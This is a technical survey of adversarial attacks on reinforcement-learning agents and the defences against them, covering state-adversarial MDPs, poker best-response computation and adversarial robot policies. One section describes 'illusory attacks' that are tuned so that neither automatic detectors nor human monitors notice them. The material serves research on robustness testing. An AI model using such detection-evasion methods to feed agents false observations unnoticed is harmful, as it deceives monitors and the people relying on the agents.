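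In the paper's demonstration, the target walks across a 10-by-10 grid with lava pits and scores 3 when it is not attacked. The attacker can act only in two corner regions. The best attack on the target's observations lowers its score to −100, and the best attack on its actions lowers it to −160. Moving the target itself lowers the score only to 0, because the target walks straight out of the lava again, even though this attack looks like the most powerful. Under the computed defence, the target takes a path between the two regions and still scores 3. This works because such a path exists and the target knows which regions to avoid. The paper acknowledges that an optimal defence may be of little use against an attacker that is too powerful.

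### When the target can't trust its observations

Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced the state-adversarial MDP in 2020 as a model of attacks on observations alone. In each true state $s$, the attacker picks a report $\tilde{s}$ from a permitted set $B(s)$. The target acts on the report, but the world moves on from the true state. If the target is fixed and has no memory, its score under the worst attack satisfies

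$$V(s) = \min_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi_\nu(a \mid \tilde{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\left[R(s,a) + \gamma V(s')\right].$$

A target that can adapt faces a hidden state, and its problem is harder than an ordinary POMDP because the attacker chooses the probabilities of errors in what the target observes. In an ordinary POMDP, a faulty sensor errs with fixed probabilities, which the target can allow for.

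Memory helps the target detect false reports. If a robot believes it was at position 3 in a corridor and has moved one step since, a report that it is now at position 9 must be false. Memory also helps the attacker, which can keep its false reports consistent with one another or adjust them to what the target has done.

Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, analyse the game when both players have full memory. They first show that in some of these games, no policy is the best defence from every starting state, however much memory it has.

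Their example has three states, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, and a discount of 0.99. Always playing action $a_1$ guarantees the maximum score of 100 from $s_2$ or $s_3$, but 0 from $s_1$. Choosing between $a_1$ and $a_2$ by a fair coin flip guarantees 50 from every state. A policy that was best from every start would therefore have to guarantee 100 from $s_2$ and $s_3$ and at least 50 from $s_1$. To score anything from $s_1$, it must at some point try $a_2$ after seeing only reports of $s_1$. But an attacker can send the same reports when the target is in $s_3$, where $a_2$ gives no reward and moves the target out of a state that gives 1 per step. The policy therefore can't guarantee 100 from $s_3$. So a claim that a target is optimally robust to false observations is incomplete without the distribution of its starting states.

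For a given distribution of starting states, an equilibrium does exist, and Kaplowitz and colleagues give the first method for approximating one when both players have memory. They assume the following:

- the game is zero-sum, with finitely many states, actions and observations, bounded rewards and a discount below 1;
- the transition probabilities and the permitted reports are known;
- the attacker sees the true state and everything the target sees and does;
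- both players remember everything they have seen and done.

The method splits each step in two. In the first half the attacker chooses a report and the target has only a dummy move, and in the second half the roles reverse. This turns the problem into a one-sided partially observable stochastic game, for which Karel Horák and colleagues had published a solver in 2023. The solver maintains a lower and an upper bound on the value $V^*(b)$ of the game for the target at each belief $b$, and refines both by exploring the beliefs that contribute most to the gap. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that their adapted version keeps the bounds valid and stops with

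$$V_{LB}(b^0) \le V^*(b^0) \le V_{UB}(b^0), \qquad V_{UB}(b^0) - V_{LB}(b^0) \le \epsilon,$$

where $b^0$ is the starting distribution. The policies read off from the two bounds form an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating. The guarantee holds if a precision setting $D$ of the search satisfies $0 < D < (1-\gamma)\epsilon / 2\delta$, where $\gamma$ is the discount per half-step and $\delta$ is half the range of possible scores. As the discount approaches 1 the permitted $D$ shrinks toward zero, so the worst-case guarantee becomes very expensive.

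A two-step game in the paper shows that an attacker with memory can hold the target to a lower score than one without. The target first chooses A, which leads to $s_2$ or $s_3$ with equal probability, or B, which leads to $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability. It then receives a report of the state and must pick the action that suits the true state. The attacker may report $s_1$ as $s_2$, $s_2$ as $s_3$, or $s_3$ as $s_1$. To hold the target to a score of 0, the attacker must report $s_2$ truthfully at most a third of the time after A and at least two thirds of the time after B. An attacker that remembers the target's first choice can do both. A memoryless attacker must use the same probability in both cases, and its best choice, one half, lets the target score 0.25.

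Giving both sides memory helped the target in a test on the Atari game Freeway, which was limited to 12 decisions and two starting positions that the attacker could make look alike. The target scored 0.857 without an attacker, about 0.759 when neither side had memory, and 0.817 when both did. So a tester can't assume that leaving out memory is the cautious choice, for the attacker or for the target.

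### How hard these games are to solve

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* proves that the defence problem is NP-hard when the attacker can falsify observations, so a fast general algorithm for it would also solve many problems that have no known fast algorithm. The problem remains NP-hard even if the defence only has to be close to optimal, and even if both players are memoryless. The proof starts from an arbitrary POMDP and lets the attacker report only what the POMDP's own sensor would have reported in each state. The attacker then has no choices to make, so defending against it is the same as solving the POMDP. The hardness therefore comes from the state being hidden from the target and would exist without an opponent. The paper takes the underlying theorems from Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), for near-optimal deterministic memoryless policies, and from Vlassis,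 Littman and Barber (2012), for memoryless policies that may randomise.

Allowing policies to use memory doesn't make the problem easy. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that solving a POMDP with a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as every problem in NP. Omid Madani and colleagues showed in 1999 that some basic questions about POMDPs with an unlimited horizon are undecidable. For example, no algorithm can determine in every case whether any plan succeeds with more than a given probability.

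A second player with its own private observations makes planning harder. In 2002 Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning for two partners who share a goal but see different things is NEXP-complete, which rules out a polynomial-time method. Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk showed in 2007 that partially observable games between competing teams are complete for NEXP with access to an NP oracle, a class at least as hard as NEXP.

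Games with one-sided information avoid part of this trouble. In Horák's setting, the informed player sees the state and everything the other player sees and does, so it can work out what the other player believes, and that single belief is enough to describe the situation. If both players have private information, each has to consider what the other believes, what the other thinks it believes, and so on. Because the game is zero-sum, the players can swap roles, so the same method should in principle also handle a poorly informed attacker against a target that sees everything. Neither arrangement covers the common case in which the attacker and the target each see something the other doesn't.

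One-sided games can still take a long time to solve. On randomly generated games, the solver of Kaplowitz and colleagues took an average of 1.5 seconds for six steps and 52 seconds for eight. A ten-step game with 3.1 million states took 2,200 seconds. Freeway, with 12 steps, took only about two seconds because many of its states behave identically and the method could merge them. Hardness theorems describe the worst case, and a particular game's structure may make it much easier to solve.

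### Attacks that must not be noticed

In all these games a permitted set limits each alteration separately. An alteration can be permissible every time and still give the attacker away over many episodes, if it changes how often the target sees certain things. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, therefore limit the attacker by the statistics of the whole record. Let $\tau$ be everything the target sees and does in an episode, with distribution $\rho_0$ when there is no attack and $\rho_\alpha$ when there is one. The attacker has to satisfy

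$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_0 \,\|\, \rho_\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \rho_0}\left[\log \frac{\rho_0(\tau)}{\rho_\alpha(\tau)}\right] \le \epsilon.$$

This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, limits how well any statistical test can tell the two situations apart. At $\epsilon = 0$ the distributions are identical, and no detector that has only the target's record can do better than chance. At any larger $\epsilon$ the evidence adds up over independent episodes, so a detector that keeps collecting them will eventually detect the attack.

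Their simplest example has one decision. The world starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 or in state 2 with probability 2/3, and the target has to choose the action that suits the state. Unattacked, it scores 1 on average. An unconstrained attacker always reports the wrong state and brings the score down to 0, but the target then sees state 1 in two thirds of episodes when it should see it in one third. An undetectable attacker always reports state 1 as state 2, and reports state 2 as state 1 only half the time. Each kind of lie accounts for a third of all episodes, so the reports have exactly the right frequencies. The target now acts correctly in the remaining third and scores 1/6. (The figures work out if the right action earns 2 in state 1 and 1/2 in state 2, and a wrong one earns nothing.)

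In longer tasks, the attacker can show the target a believable but false episode, simulated from a false starting position, that follows the real physics in response to the target's actions. Franzmeyer and colleagues built such attacks for four simulated control tasks, and also trained attackers with a small positive $\epsilon$. An automatic detector with a 3% false alarm rate caught earlier kinds of attack almost every time, but very rarely caught the trained $\epsilon$-limited attacks. Ten human volunteers who watched videos of two of the tasks did no better on the limited attacks, though a group this small would have revealed only a large difference.

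The targets in these experiments were fixed. If the target can also adapt, its policy can include a test for tampering, and the attacker has to keep track of everything the target has seen. Franzmeyer and colleagues leave the equilibria of this game to future work. For a tester, the right limit on the attacker depends on how the agent will be deployed. An undetectable attacker's score is a fair estimate of the danger if someone monitors the agent and can step in, but understates it otherwise.

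### Learning against an opponent that reacts

Equilibrium theory describes where two adapting players might end up, but not how much they lose along the way. Learning theory measures this loss as regret, the difference between the learner's score and the score of the best fixed policy. Ordinary regret is calculated as if the opponent would have made the same moves whatever the learner did, which is wrong for an opponent that adapts. Suppose a guard watches the right door all week and the attacker goes left. Ordinary regret compares this guard with one that watched the left door and caught the attacker, but the attacker would have gone right if the guard had watched the left door.

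Policy regret takes this reaction into account. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, defines it over $T$ episodes as

$$PR(T) = \max_{\pi^*} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ V^{\pi^*}\!\big(R_\infty(\pi^*)\big) - V^{\pi^t}(g^t) \right].$$

The first term is the score that a fixed policy $\pi^*$ would have had against $R_\infty(\pi^*)$, the opponent's settled response to that policy. The second is the learner's actual score in episode $t$, with policy $\pi^t$ against the opponent's policy $g^t$. The learner can be a target that its developer updates between episodes, or an attacker that trains against a target that reacts.

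Arora proves that an algorithm can keep policy regret to roughly $\sqrt{T}$, so the average loss per episode shrinks toward zero, though cutting it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many episodes. The result requires the opponent to react by a fixed rule to only the learner's last $m$ policies, because no algorithm can guarantee a vanishing average loss against an opponent with unlimited memory. An extension covers memory that fades geometrically. The opponent must also respond in nearly the same way to policies that look nearly the same to it. Any difference between two candidate models of the world must show up in a short window of the learner's observations. The learner's family of models must contain the true one, and each model must give every possible record of an episode a probability above some minimum.

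The algorithm works in long blocks of episodes. At the start of each block it keeps every model that fits the data well enough, and adopts the policy that would score highest under the most favourable of these models. It discards the first $m-1$ episodes, while the opponent is still reacting to older policies, and then collects data for up to $2^e$ episodes in block $e$. If the new data contradict the favourable model, the block ends early. Each change of policy wastes episodes while the opponent readjusts, so the learner does well to change rarely. Apart from constants and further logarithmic factors, the policy regret is at most

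$$m H \log T \;+\; H\sqrt{T\, d_E\, \bar{\beta}_T},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps per episode, $d_E$ measures the complexity of the family of models, and $\bar{\beta}_T$ reflects how loosely the data constrain them. No algorithm can improve on the growth with $\sqrt{d_E T}$. Arora shows this with a game in which the state is visible and the opponent never changes, so the $\sqrt{T}$ isn't a price of hidden information or of adaptation.

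These two complications enter through the other factors, which can be very large. For games described by tables, Arora's limit on $d_E$ includes the number of possible observations of each player raised to the power of the window length. With ten observations per player and a window of three steps, this factor alone is a million. The bound also covers only the number of episodes, not the computation. At the start of each block, the algorithm has to find the best policy across all the models it has kept, which involves partially observed planning problems of the kind that the complexity theorems show to be hard.

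### Beyond finite tables

Most of these guarantees are for games that can be written as finite tables. A target that receives a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels in 256 shades has $256^{7056}$ possible observations, so a method whose running time is polynomial in that number is impractical. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* extends beyond finite tables by showing that an optimal attack is also efficient to compute when the environment and the target's policy are both linear in known features, because the attacker's meta-MDP is then linear too. A neural network's policy generally isn't linear in known features.

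The dynamics of a real system are also unknown. To solve Freeway, Kaplowitz and colleagues listed every situation reachable within 12 decisions, which is possible in an emulator but not with a physical robot. Arora's learner can start without knowing the dynamics, but only if the true dynamics are in its family of models, which a tester is unlikely to be able to confirm.

In practice, developers train neural networks against each other, in alternation or together, and measure the scores. Some now do this with language models. An exact best response to a frozen target would score at least $v^*$, and an exact best response by the target would hold a frozen attacker to at most $v^*$, so these scores would bracket the value of the game. Trained networks usually fall short of a best response, so their scores may lie on either side of $v^*$. If retraining the target halves the attacker's wins,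 the target may have come closer to optimal play, or it may have learned to beat this one attacker while remaining vulnerable to others. Training a new attacker against the retrained target can reveal such a vulnerability but can't prove that the target has come closer to optimal play.

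## Checks in games whose worst case can be computed

A trained attacker's winnings are usually only a lower bound on what a best response would win. In some card and board games, however, a computer can calculate the best response exactly. Researchers can then train an attacker in the ordinary way and measure what share of the best response's winnings it gets.

Games with hidden cards or moves suit this purpose because the attacker has to act without knowing the full state. Leduc poker, a miniature poker game, is a common choice. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on exploiting weak opponents, counts 936 information sets in it. An information set is a group of situations that look the same to the player whose turn it is, for instance because only the opponent's card differs. A policy for Leduc poker therefore fits in a table with 936 rows, and a computer can find the exact best response to it.

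### Walking through the game tree

An invented game with three cards shows how the computation works. Each player puts one chip in the pot. The attacker always holds a king, and the target is equally likely to get an ace or a queen. The target can check or bet one more chip. If it checks, the higher card wins the pot. If it bets, the attacker can call or fold. Suppose the target always bets with an ace and bets half the time with a queen.

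*Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) describes the standard method as a walk through the game tree, which branches to show every possible deal and sequence of moves. On the way down, the program records each situation's reach probability, the chance that the deal and the target's choices lead there. In the example, a bet with an ace has a reach probability of 0.5, a bet with a queen 0.25 and a check with a queen 0.25. At the end of each branch, the program multiplies the attacker's winnings by the reach probability and adds up the results for situations that the attacker can't tell apart. On the way back up, it takes the largest total where the attacker has a choice, and adds the totals where the target's choice or the deal determines what happens next.

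After a bet, calling is worth 0.5 × (−2) + 0.25 × 2 = −0.5, and folding is worth 0.75 × (−1) = −0.75, so the attacker should call. The checks add 0.25, so the attacker's best response loses 1/4 of a chip per game. An optimal target would bet with a queen only a third of the time and win 1/3 of a chip per game, so this target's exploitability is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12.

The program must add up each move's value across the target's possible cards before it chooses a move. If it picked the better move for each card separately, it would fold against the ace and call against the queen, for a score of +0.25, which no attacker can achieve without seeing the card.

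The walk visits every state once, which takes too long in a full-sized game. Johanson and colleagues count 9.17 × 10<sup>17</sup> states in two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. At three billion states per second, the walk would take about ten years.

Four changes reduce the work. The program walks only through the public events (the bets and the shared cards) and handles all of a player's possible hands, up to 1,326, together at each one, so it doesn't repeatedly look up the same probabilities in the target's policy. At the end of a game, it sorts the hands by strength to avoid comparing every pair. It treats suits as interchangeable where the rules make them so. It also splits the tree into 24,570 parts that separate processors can solve. The whole computation then takes 76 days of processor time, or a little over a day on 72 processors.

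Johanson and colleagues measured the exploitability of programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, meaning how much each loses to a best response, in thousandths of a big blind per game. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets, and a player who folds every hand loses 750 on this scale.) Against Rockhopper, the top-ranked program, three others lost between 1 and 7, so the four looked about equally good. But their exploitability ranged from 135 to 300, and Rockhopper's was the highest. A strong professional aims to win about 50. Johanson and colleagues add that an adversary who didn't know a program's complete strategy beforehand would be unlikely to win as much as the best response does.

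### Local best response

In no-limit poker a player can bet any number of chips, and the game has more than 10<sup>160</sup> decision points, so even the faster walk is infeasible. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) instead uses a simple attacker called local best response.

The attacker doesn't see the target's cards, but it can query the probability that the target would take each action with any possible hand. It starts by treating all possible hands as equally likely. Each time the target acts, the attacker uses the probability of that action with each hand to update its belief about the target's hand by Bayes' rule.

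To choose a move, the attacker looks one action ahead and assumes that both players will then check or call until the cards are shown. Let $P$ be the pot, $c$ the cost of calling, and $w$ the chance of winning against the hands the target may hold. For a raise of $a$, let $f$ be the chance that the target folds and $w'$ the chance of winning if it doesn't. The attacker compares

$$U(\text{call}) = wP - (1-w)c$$

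with

$$U(\text{raise}) = fP + (1-f)\left[w'(P+a) - (1-w')(c+a)\right],$$

and folds if nothing is worth more than zero. For example, let the pot be 10 chips with nothing to call, and let the attacker's chance of winning be 0.3. Checking is worth 3. If a bet of 10 would make the target fold half the time and leave the attacker a chance of 0.25 otherwise, the bet is worth 5 + 0.5 × (5 − 7.5) = 3.75. So a weak hand is worth betting here, and the attacker knows this only because it knows how often the target would fold.

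Lisý and Bowling tested local best response against four competition poker programs, including Slumbot and Act1, which had come second and third in 2016. Matches among that year's top three had all ended with a difference of less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand. In its most successful setting, local best response won at least 3,300 thousandths of a big blind per hand from each of the four programs, and more than 5,000 from one of them. The programs would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every hand. The 2016 winner was not tested because its developers couldn't support the evaluation in time.

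The programs' design explains much of the contrast. Each had learned to play a simplified game that lumps similar hands together and allows only a few bet sizes. Local best response won most of its chips with bet sizes that these simplified games almost always included, so the main fault was lumping hands together. The programs' competition opponents had the same basic design and were built to play near equilibrium, so they were poorly suited to finding this fault. Match results also ranked the programs differently than local best response did. Slumbot beat Act1 when they met, but lost more to local best response.

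Lisý and Bowling also report that the attacker can do worse with more options. It won 763 from Slumbot with 56 bet sizes available throughout the hand, but 3,763 when they forced it to check or call in the first two of the four betting rounds. A true best response can't gain from losing options, but this attacker did because the restriction kept it from betting large amounts before it had learned much about the target's hand.

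In another test, the target didn't group hands together, but its strategy covered only two bet sizes. When limited to those sizes, a full best response would have won 90 per hand, while local best response lost 536. A tester who saw only that loss might have concluded that the program was safe. With all 56 sizes, local best response won 2,403 per hand.

### Learning the best response

Timbers and colleagues wanted a method that didn't depend on rules of thumb about poker. Theirs, ISMCTS-BR, uses the same knowledge of the target but replaces the one-step calculation with a deeper search and a neural network. Whenever the attacker has to move, it does the following:

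1. It computes the exact probability of every hidden state, such as every hand the target might hold, from the target's policy and the play so far, and draws one at random.
2. It plays the game forward in simulation from that state. The target's moves come from the target's policy. The attacker's own moves come from a rule that favours moves with good results so far, moves the network recommends and moves it has rarely tried.
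3. When the simulation reaches a situation that isn't yet in the search tree, it stops, and the network estimates the final score. If the game has ended, the actual score takes the estimate's place.
4. It adds the result to the records for the situations it passed through. These records are filed by what the attacker would have observed, so the attacker can't plan to play differently against two hands it can't tell apart.
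5. After many simulations, it chooses its real move according to how often it tried each one.

After the game, training adjusts the network to predict the final score and to recommend the moves the search preferred. Better recommendations make the next search more effective, and the cycle repeats. An earlier version of this search didn't draw hidden states from the correct probabilities, so it didn't approach the best response even with unlimited simulations.

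The attacker needs the target's action probabilities in the first two steps, which makes this a grey-box method. Timbers and colleagues point out that approximate probabilities are enough, so if the target gives only an action, the tester can query it repeatedly or train a second network to imitate it. A poor imitation weakens the attack, but whatever the attacker wins from the real target still shows that the target can lose at least that much.

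The first step also works only when there are few enough hidden states to list. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) describes a network that learns to generate plausible hidden states instead of listing them. The method is meant to produce stronger play, and the network has to be retrained as the player's strategy changes. An attacker facing a fixed target wouldn't need to keep retraining it, though errors in the generated states would make the attacker's beliefs less accurate.

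Timbers and colleagues tested ISMCTS-BR on targets whose exact worst case was known, in games including Goofspiel, a bidding game with cards, and Scotland Yard, a chase on a map.

| Target | Game | Share of the exact best response's winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | Leduc poker, small Goofspiel and Scotland Yard | 95–99% |
| Random moves | Limit hold'em | 90% |
| Always calls | Limit hold'em | 97% |
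| Always raises | Limit hold'em | 89% |
| Rough equilibrium | Small Goofspiel and Scotland Yard | 95–99.9% |

The last row is the hardest test because those targets respond to the state of the game. Timbers and colleagues produced them by stopping a standard equilibrium-finding algorithm after ten rounds, so that some weakness remained. In limit hold'em, against a target that played random moves, local best response found only about 65% of the target's weakness.

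The results in Leduc poker illustrate why Timbers and colleagues also consider how hard an exploit is to learn. A target that always folds and a rough equilibrium have almost the same exploitability, 1 and 1.01, but the attacker took longer to learn to exploit the equilibrium.

### From small games to large ones

These shares don't carry over to large games. Against a reconstruction of Slumbot, which Slumbot's author helped to set up, the learned attacker won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Local best response won less than that against the original when it could bet in every round. With the same bet sizes but no betting in the first two rounds, it won 4,020, more than three times the learned attacker's result. The learned attacker could have played the same way, since all the necessary moves were open to it. Unless the reconstruction was much harder to beat than the original,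 the attacker missed most of the weakness.

The same paper's experiments with Go, a game with no hidden information, show how much a result can depend on the attacker's training. Timbers and colleagues attacked two versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself. One version won only about 23% of its games against the other but seemed more robust, because the attacker beat it 20% of the time and beat the other version 40% of the time. The researchers then trained the attacker in stages, starting against an AlphaZero that searched one simulated line before each move and raising the number to the full 800. The attacker's win rate rose to around 90%. The earlier searches for failures had therefore been far from complete, so the 20% and 40% figures are weak evidence about which version is more robust.

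Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, explain why games of Leduc's size are a poor guide to large ones. In a small game, an agent meets the same few situations repeatedly and has to get the probabilities exactly right, whereas in a large game it has to play well in a vast number of situations it has never met. They released programs that compute exact exploitability in 30 to 90 seconds for five bigger games, each with millions of information sets, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players don't see each other's moves. These games are a more demanding check than Leduc, though four of the five are much alike and all are far smaller than no-limit poker.

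When the exact answer is impractical to compute, recent papers look for signs that a search has failed. *NashDreamer* (2026) trains ten attackers per target by ordinary reinforcement learning and reports the best attacker's score. It compares that score with the one the target's policy gets against itself. An attacker could always copy that policy, so if the best attacker scores lower, this proves that the search missed a better one.

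The amount of computation needed for a check also varies. *NashDreamer* gives its attackers a tenth of the training steps of its longest-trained target, on the grounds that beating a fixed opponent is easier than finding an equilibrium. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026), training a target for a sequential game took less than four hours, but estimating its exploitability took up to 12 hours.

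*How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026), a study of takeover auctions, first calibrates its attacker on targets of known exploitability. It creates these targets by solving a small auction and mixing the equilibrium policy with random bidding in different proportions. Comparing the attacker's scores with the known values shows that it can't detect exploitability below about 0.01. The paper therefore interprets a score of zero in an auction too large to solve as exploitability below that level, while acknowledging that this doesn't prove equilibrium. This interpretation assumes that the attacker is as effective in the large auction as in the small one. The calibration targets also make mistakes throughout the auction because they sometimes bid randomly, whereas a trained target's worst mistake may be in a line of play that the attacker never tries.

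Without calibration, a fall in the attacker's score doesn't prove that the target has come closer to optimal play. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained attackers against successive versions of Solly, an agent for the three-player bluffing game Liar's Poker. The attackers won about 1 unit per round from an early version and about 0.25 from later ones.

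## Experiments in simulated robot and video games

Nobody can compute a best response for two humanoid robots in a physics simulator. Experimenters can still compare a trained attacker with other opponents and alter the target to find out why it loses. Gleave and colleagues did both in 2019. Later researchers have tested the explanations Gleave's group gave and tried to fix the fault it found.

### Four robot games

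Their targets came from a public collection by Trapit Bansal and colleagues, who had trained pairs of robots by self-play (practice against old versions of each other) for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues attacked 11 of these policies in four games:

- You Shall Not Pass, the game of the runner and the blocker (one target);
- Kick and Defend, a penalty shootout between two humanoids (three targets);
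- Sumo Humans, in which a humanoid wins by staying upright after its opponent has fallen (three targets);
- Sumo Ants, the same contest between four-legged robots (four targets).

Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the target's training. This took about eight hours on four processor cores. Attackers received a reward only at the end of each episode. For comparison, the targets also played the ordinary opponents from the collection, an opponent that moved at random, and one that never moved.

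In You Shall Not Pass, the ordinary blocker won 47% of rounds, compared with 86% for the one trained as an attacker. Random and motionless blockers won less than 1%, so strange behavior alone isn't enough to make the runner fall. In Kick and Defend, the attacking goalkeepers beat most of the kickers without ever standing up. But random or motionless goalkeepers won as many as 30 to 50% of rounds, so the kickers often failed even without a trained opponent.

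An attacker in Sumo Humans loses at once if it lies down, so the attackers learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One target fell over in 88% of episodes while trying to tackle the kneeling robot. The attackers won only 62% and 45% of episodes against the other two targets, less than ordinary opponents did. The search therefore missed better attacks, and these two results are weak evidence of how robust the targets were. The attackers in Sumo Ants also did badly.

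### Why the runner falls

The blocker might have won by getting in the way, or because seeing it disrupted the runner's behavior. Gleave and colleagues tested these explanations by playing the same blocker against the masked runner, which can't see where the blocker is.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Trained attacker | 86% | 1% |

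The attacker's body and the physics are the same in both columns. Only the runner's view differs, so the runner must have been losing because of how it reacted to what it saw. An ideal player would ignore unhelpful information, but the runner had not learned to ignore a robot lying on the floor.

Masking doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the runner much worse against an ordinary blocker. The attacker in the table had also trained against a runner that could see, and a new attacker could train against the masked runner and get in its way.

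Guo, Wu and colleagues repeated the test with their own attackers in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (2021). With masking, the share of rounds won or drawn rose from 26% to 98% for the runner and from 14% to 94% for the kicker. It rose only from 53% to 67% in Sumo Humans and hardly changed in Sumo Ants. The explanation therefore holds well for two of the four games.

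When they reran the original attack on the runner, the attacker also won less often than first reported, in about 52% of rounds. Part of the difference may be that Gleave and colleagues reported the best of five attackers, while Guo and colleagues averaged over six runs. The scoring may also matter, because in the version of the game that Guo and colleagues describe, a blocker that stops the runner but falls over gets nothing, so it has no incentive to win lying down.

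Gleave and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the activations in the target's network during rounds against an ordinary opponent, then used the model to measure how unusual the activations were against other opponents. The trained attacker produced the most unusual activations. The random opponent produced activations nearly as unusual but almost never beat the runner, so causing unusual activations isn't enough to make a network fail. In Sumo Humans, even two ordinary opponents produced activations as unusual as the random opponent's.

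Their other explanation is that a target is easier to fool when the attacker controls more of the values in its input. Image classifiers seem easier to fool when their inputs are larger, and the same might hold for agents. The attacker's joint positions supply 24 numbers to the target in Sumo Humans and 15 in Sumo Ants. The attackers did much worse in Sumo Ants, which fits this explanation. But a four-legged robot is presumably also harder to knock over than a humanoid, and the comparison covers only two kinds of body.

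Czempin and Gleave ran a cleaner test in Simple Push, where the standard attack had failed. They added a channel through which each player sends the other a token at every step. The tokens affect neither movement nor score, so an optimal player ignores them. The attack succeeded with 50 or more possible tokens but failed with ten. This isn't conclusive because the larger channels also made training slower and less stable, which may have produced weaker targets.

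### Retraining the target

To repair the runner, Gleave and colleagues trained it against the attacker that had beaten it. This cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its skill against an ordinary blocker. When they trained it against both opponents, it kept most of that skill, although the ordinary blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

They then trained new attackers against the repaired runners. These won at least as often as the first attacker had, so by win rate the repair had not made the runners safer. The first attacker had made the runner fall without touching it, while the new ones lay down where the runner would trip over them. Gleave and colleagues consider this change progress, because an attacker could no longer confuse the runner by appearance alone.

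Czempin and Gleave suspected that the runner had trained against too few kinds of opponent. In their population-based training, the protected agent trains against $n$ opponents that differ only in their random initial weights. Training alternates between the agent and the opponents, and each opponent trains for as many steps as the agent does, so the procedure takes $n+1$ times as many training steps as training the agent alone.

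In Laser Tag, they measured how long an attacker had to train before it outscored its target. Attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average against targets trained by 25 million steps of self-play. They needed almost twice as long against agents that had trained with 80 opponents, but with further training they did eventually win on average. Attackers of self-play agents got worse after about 20 million steps, so by the end self-play looked like the safer method. But an attacker can stop early and keep its best policy, so this decline doesn't show that self-play agents are safer.

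Two opponents were enough in Simple Push, and using 16 did not clearly help. Attackers needed at least as much training as the target to outscore it, and even with twice as much, their advantage was small. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the difference between the games comes from how many broad strategies each allows, with few in Simple Push.

This method doesn't guarantee that the agent will withstand an attacker that trains for longer. It delays the attacker, which helps a developer who can limit how many rounds a stranger plays against the agent. An attacker with its own copy of the agent faces no such limit.

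### A defence with a proof

In *PATROL*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) aimed directly for a Nash equilibrium. They had found that retraining the two players in turn did not converge, even after ten rounds in each of four games. PATROL instead keeps a pool of policies for each side and, in every round, trains each policy against its strongest opponent in the pool.

Their theorem concerns the pair of policies $(\pi_\alpha^*, \pi_\nu^*)$ that the method reaches. With $V$ as the attacker's score, it states that for every alternative $\pi_\alpha$ and $\pi_\nu$,

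$$V(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu^*) - \epsilon \;\le\; V(\pi_\alpha^*, \pi_\nu^*) \;\le\; V(\pi_\alpha^*, \pi_\nu) + \epsilon.$$

The left-hand inequality guarantees that no attacker, however it trains, can score more than $\epsilon$ higher against the target $\pi_\nu^*$ than the target's own training partner does. The term $\epsilon$ is the error in the method's score estimates, and it shrinks as the method collects more episodes.

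The proof assumes that the game is zero-sum, that scores change smoothly with the policies, that the learning rate stays within certain limits, and that the pool is large enough to contain the strongest possible opponent. In the experiments, each pool held two policies, and nothing ensures that either one is a best response to a humanoid. The evidence for the trained robots therefore comes from the measurements rather than the theorem.

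The researchers attacked PATROL's agents in six games, including the four robot games, using the method of Gleave and colleagues and another that also rewards the attacker for changing the target's actions. On average, the attackers never won more often than the target's own training partner. Attackers of self-play agents often did, although in Sumo Ants the results for the two kinds of agent were hard to distinguish. Training with PATROL took about 1.8 times as long as self-play. For You Shall Not Pass, it took 41.5 hours compared with 24.

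Even a valid guarantee of this kind doesn't mean that the target wins often. PATROL's runner won only 24% of rounds against PATROL's blocker, though a self-play runner did worse against the same blocker, winning 14%. The game may favour the blocker so much that no runner could do much better, or neither policy may be close to optimal, but we can't tell which without knowing the game's minimax value.

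### How the reward shapes the search

Many real games are not zero-sum, for instance because they penalise both players for a draw or give a bonus for good form. In such a game, an attacker that maximises its own reward doesn't necessarily lower the target's. Guo and colleagues therefore trained their attackers to maximise their own expected reward minus the target's. They assumed that the attacker can see the target's reward during training, which is often possible because the reward depends on visible results.

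Sumo Ants shows what this changes. In their version, both players lose 1,000 points for a draw.

| Result for the attacker | Its own reward | Its reward minus the target's |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Draw | −1,000 | 0 |
| Loss | −1,000 | −2,000 |

A draw is no better than a loss for an attacker that counts only its own reward, but it is better for one that counts the difference between its reward and the target's. The rules declared a draw if a player fell from the arena without touching its opponent, so the second kind of attacker learned to jump off. It avoided losing in about 88% of rounds, and masking the target made no difference. Finding this loophole in the game is useful, but retraining the target would not help. Gleave and colleagues had changed the rule so that the fallen player loses.

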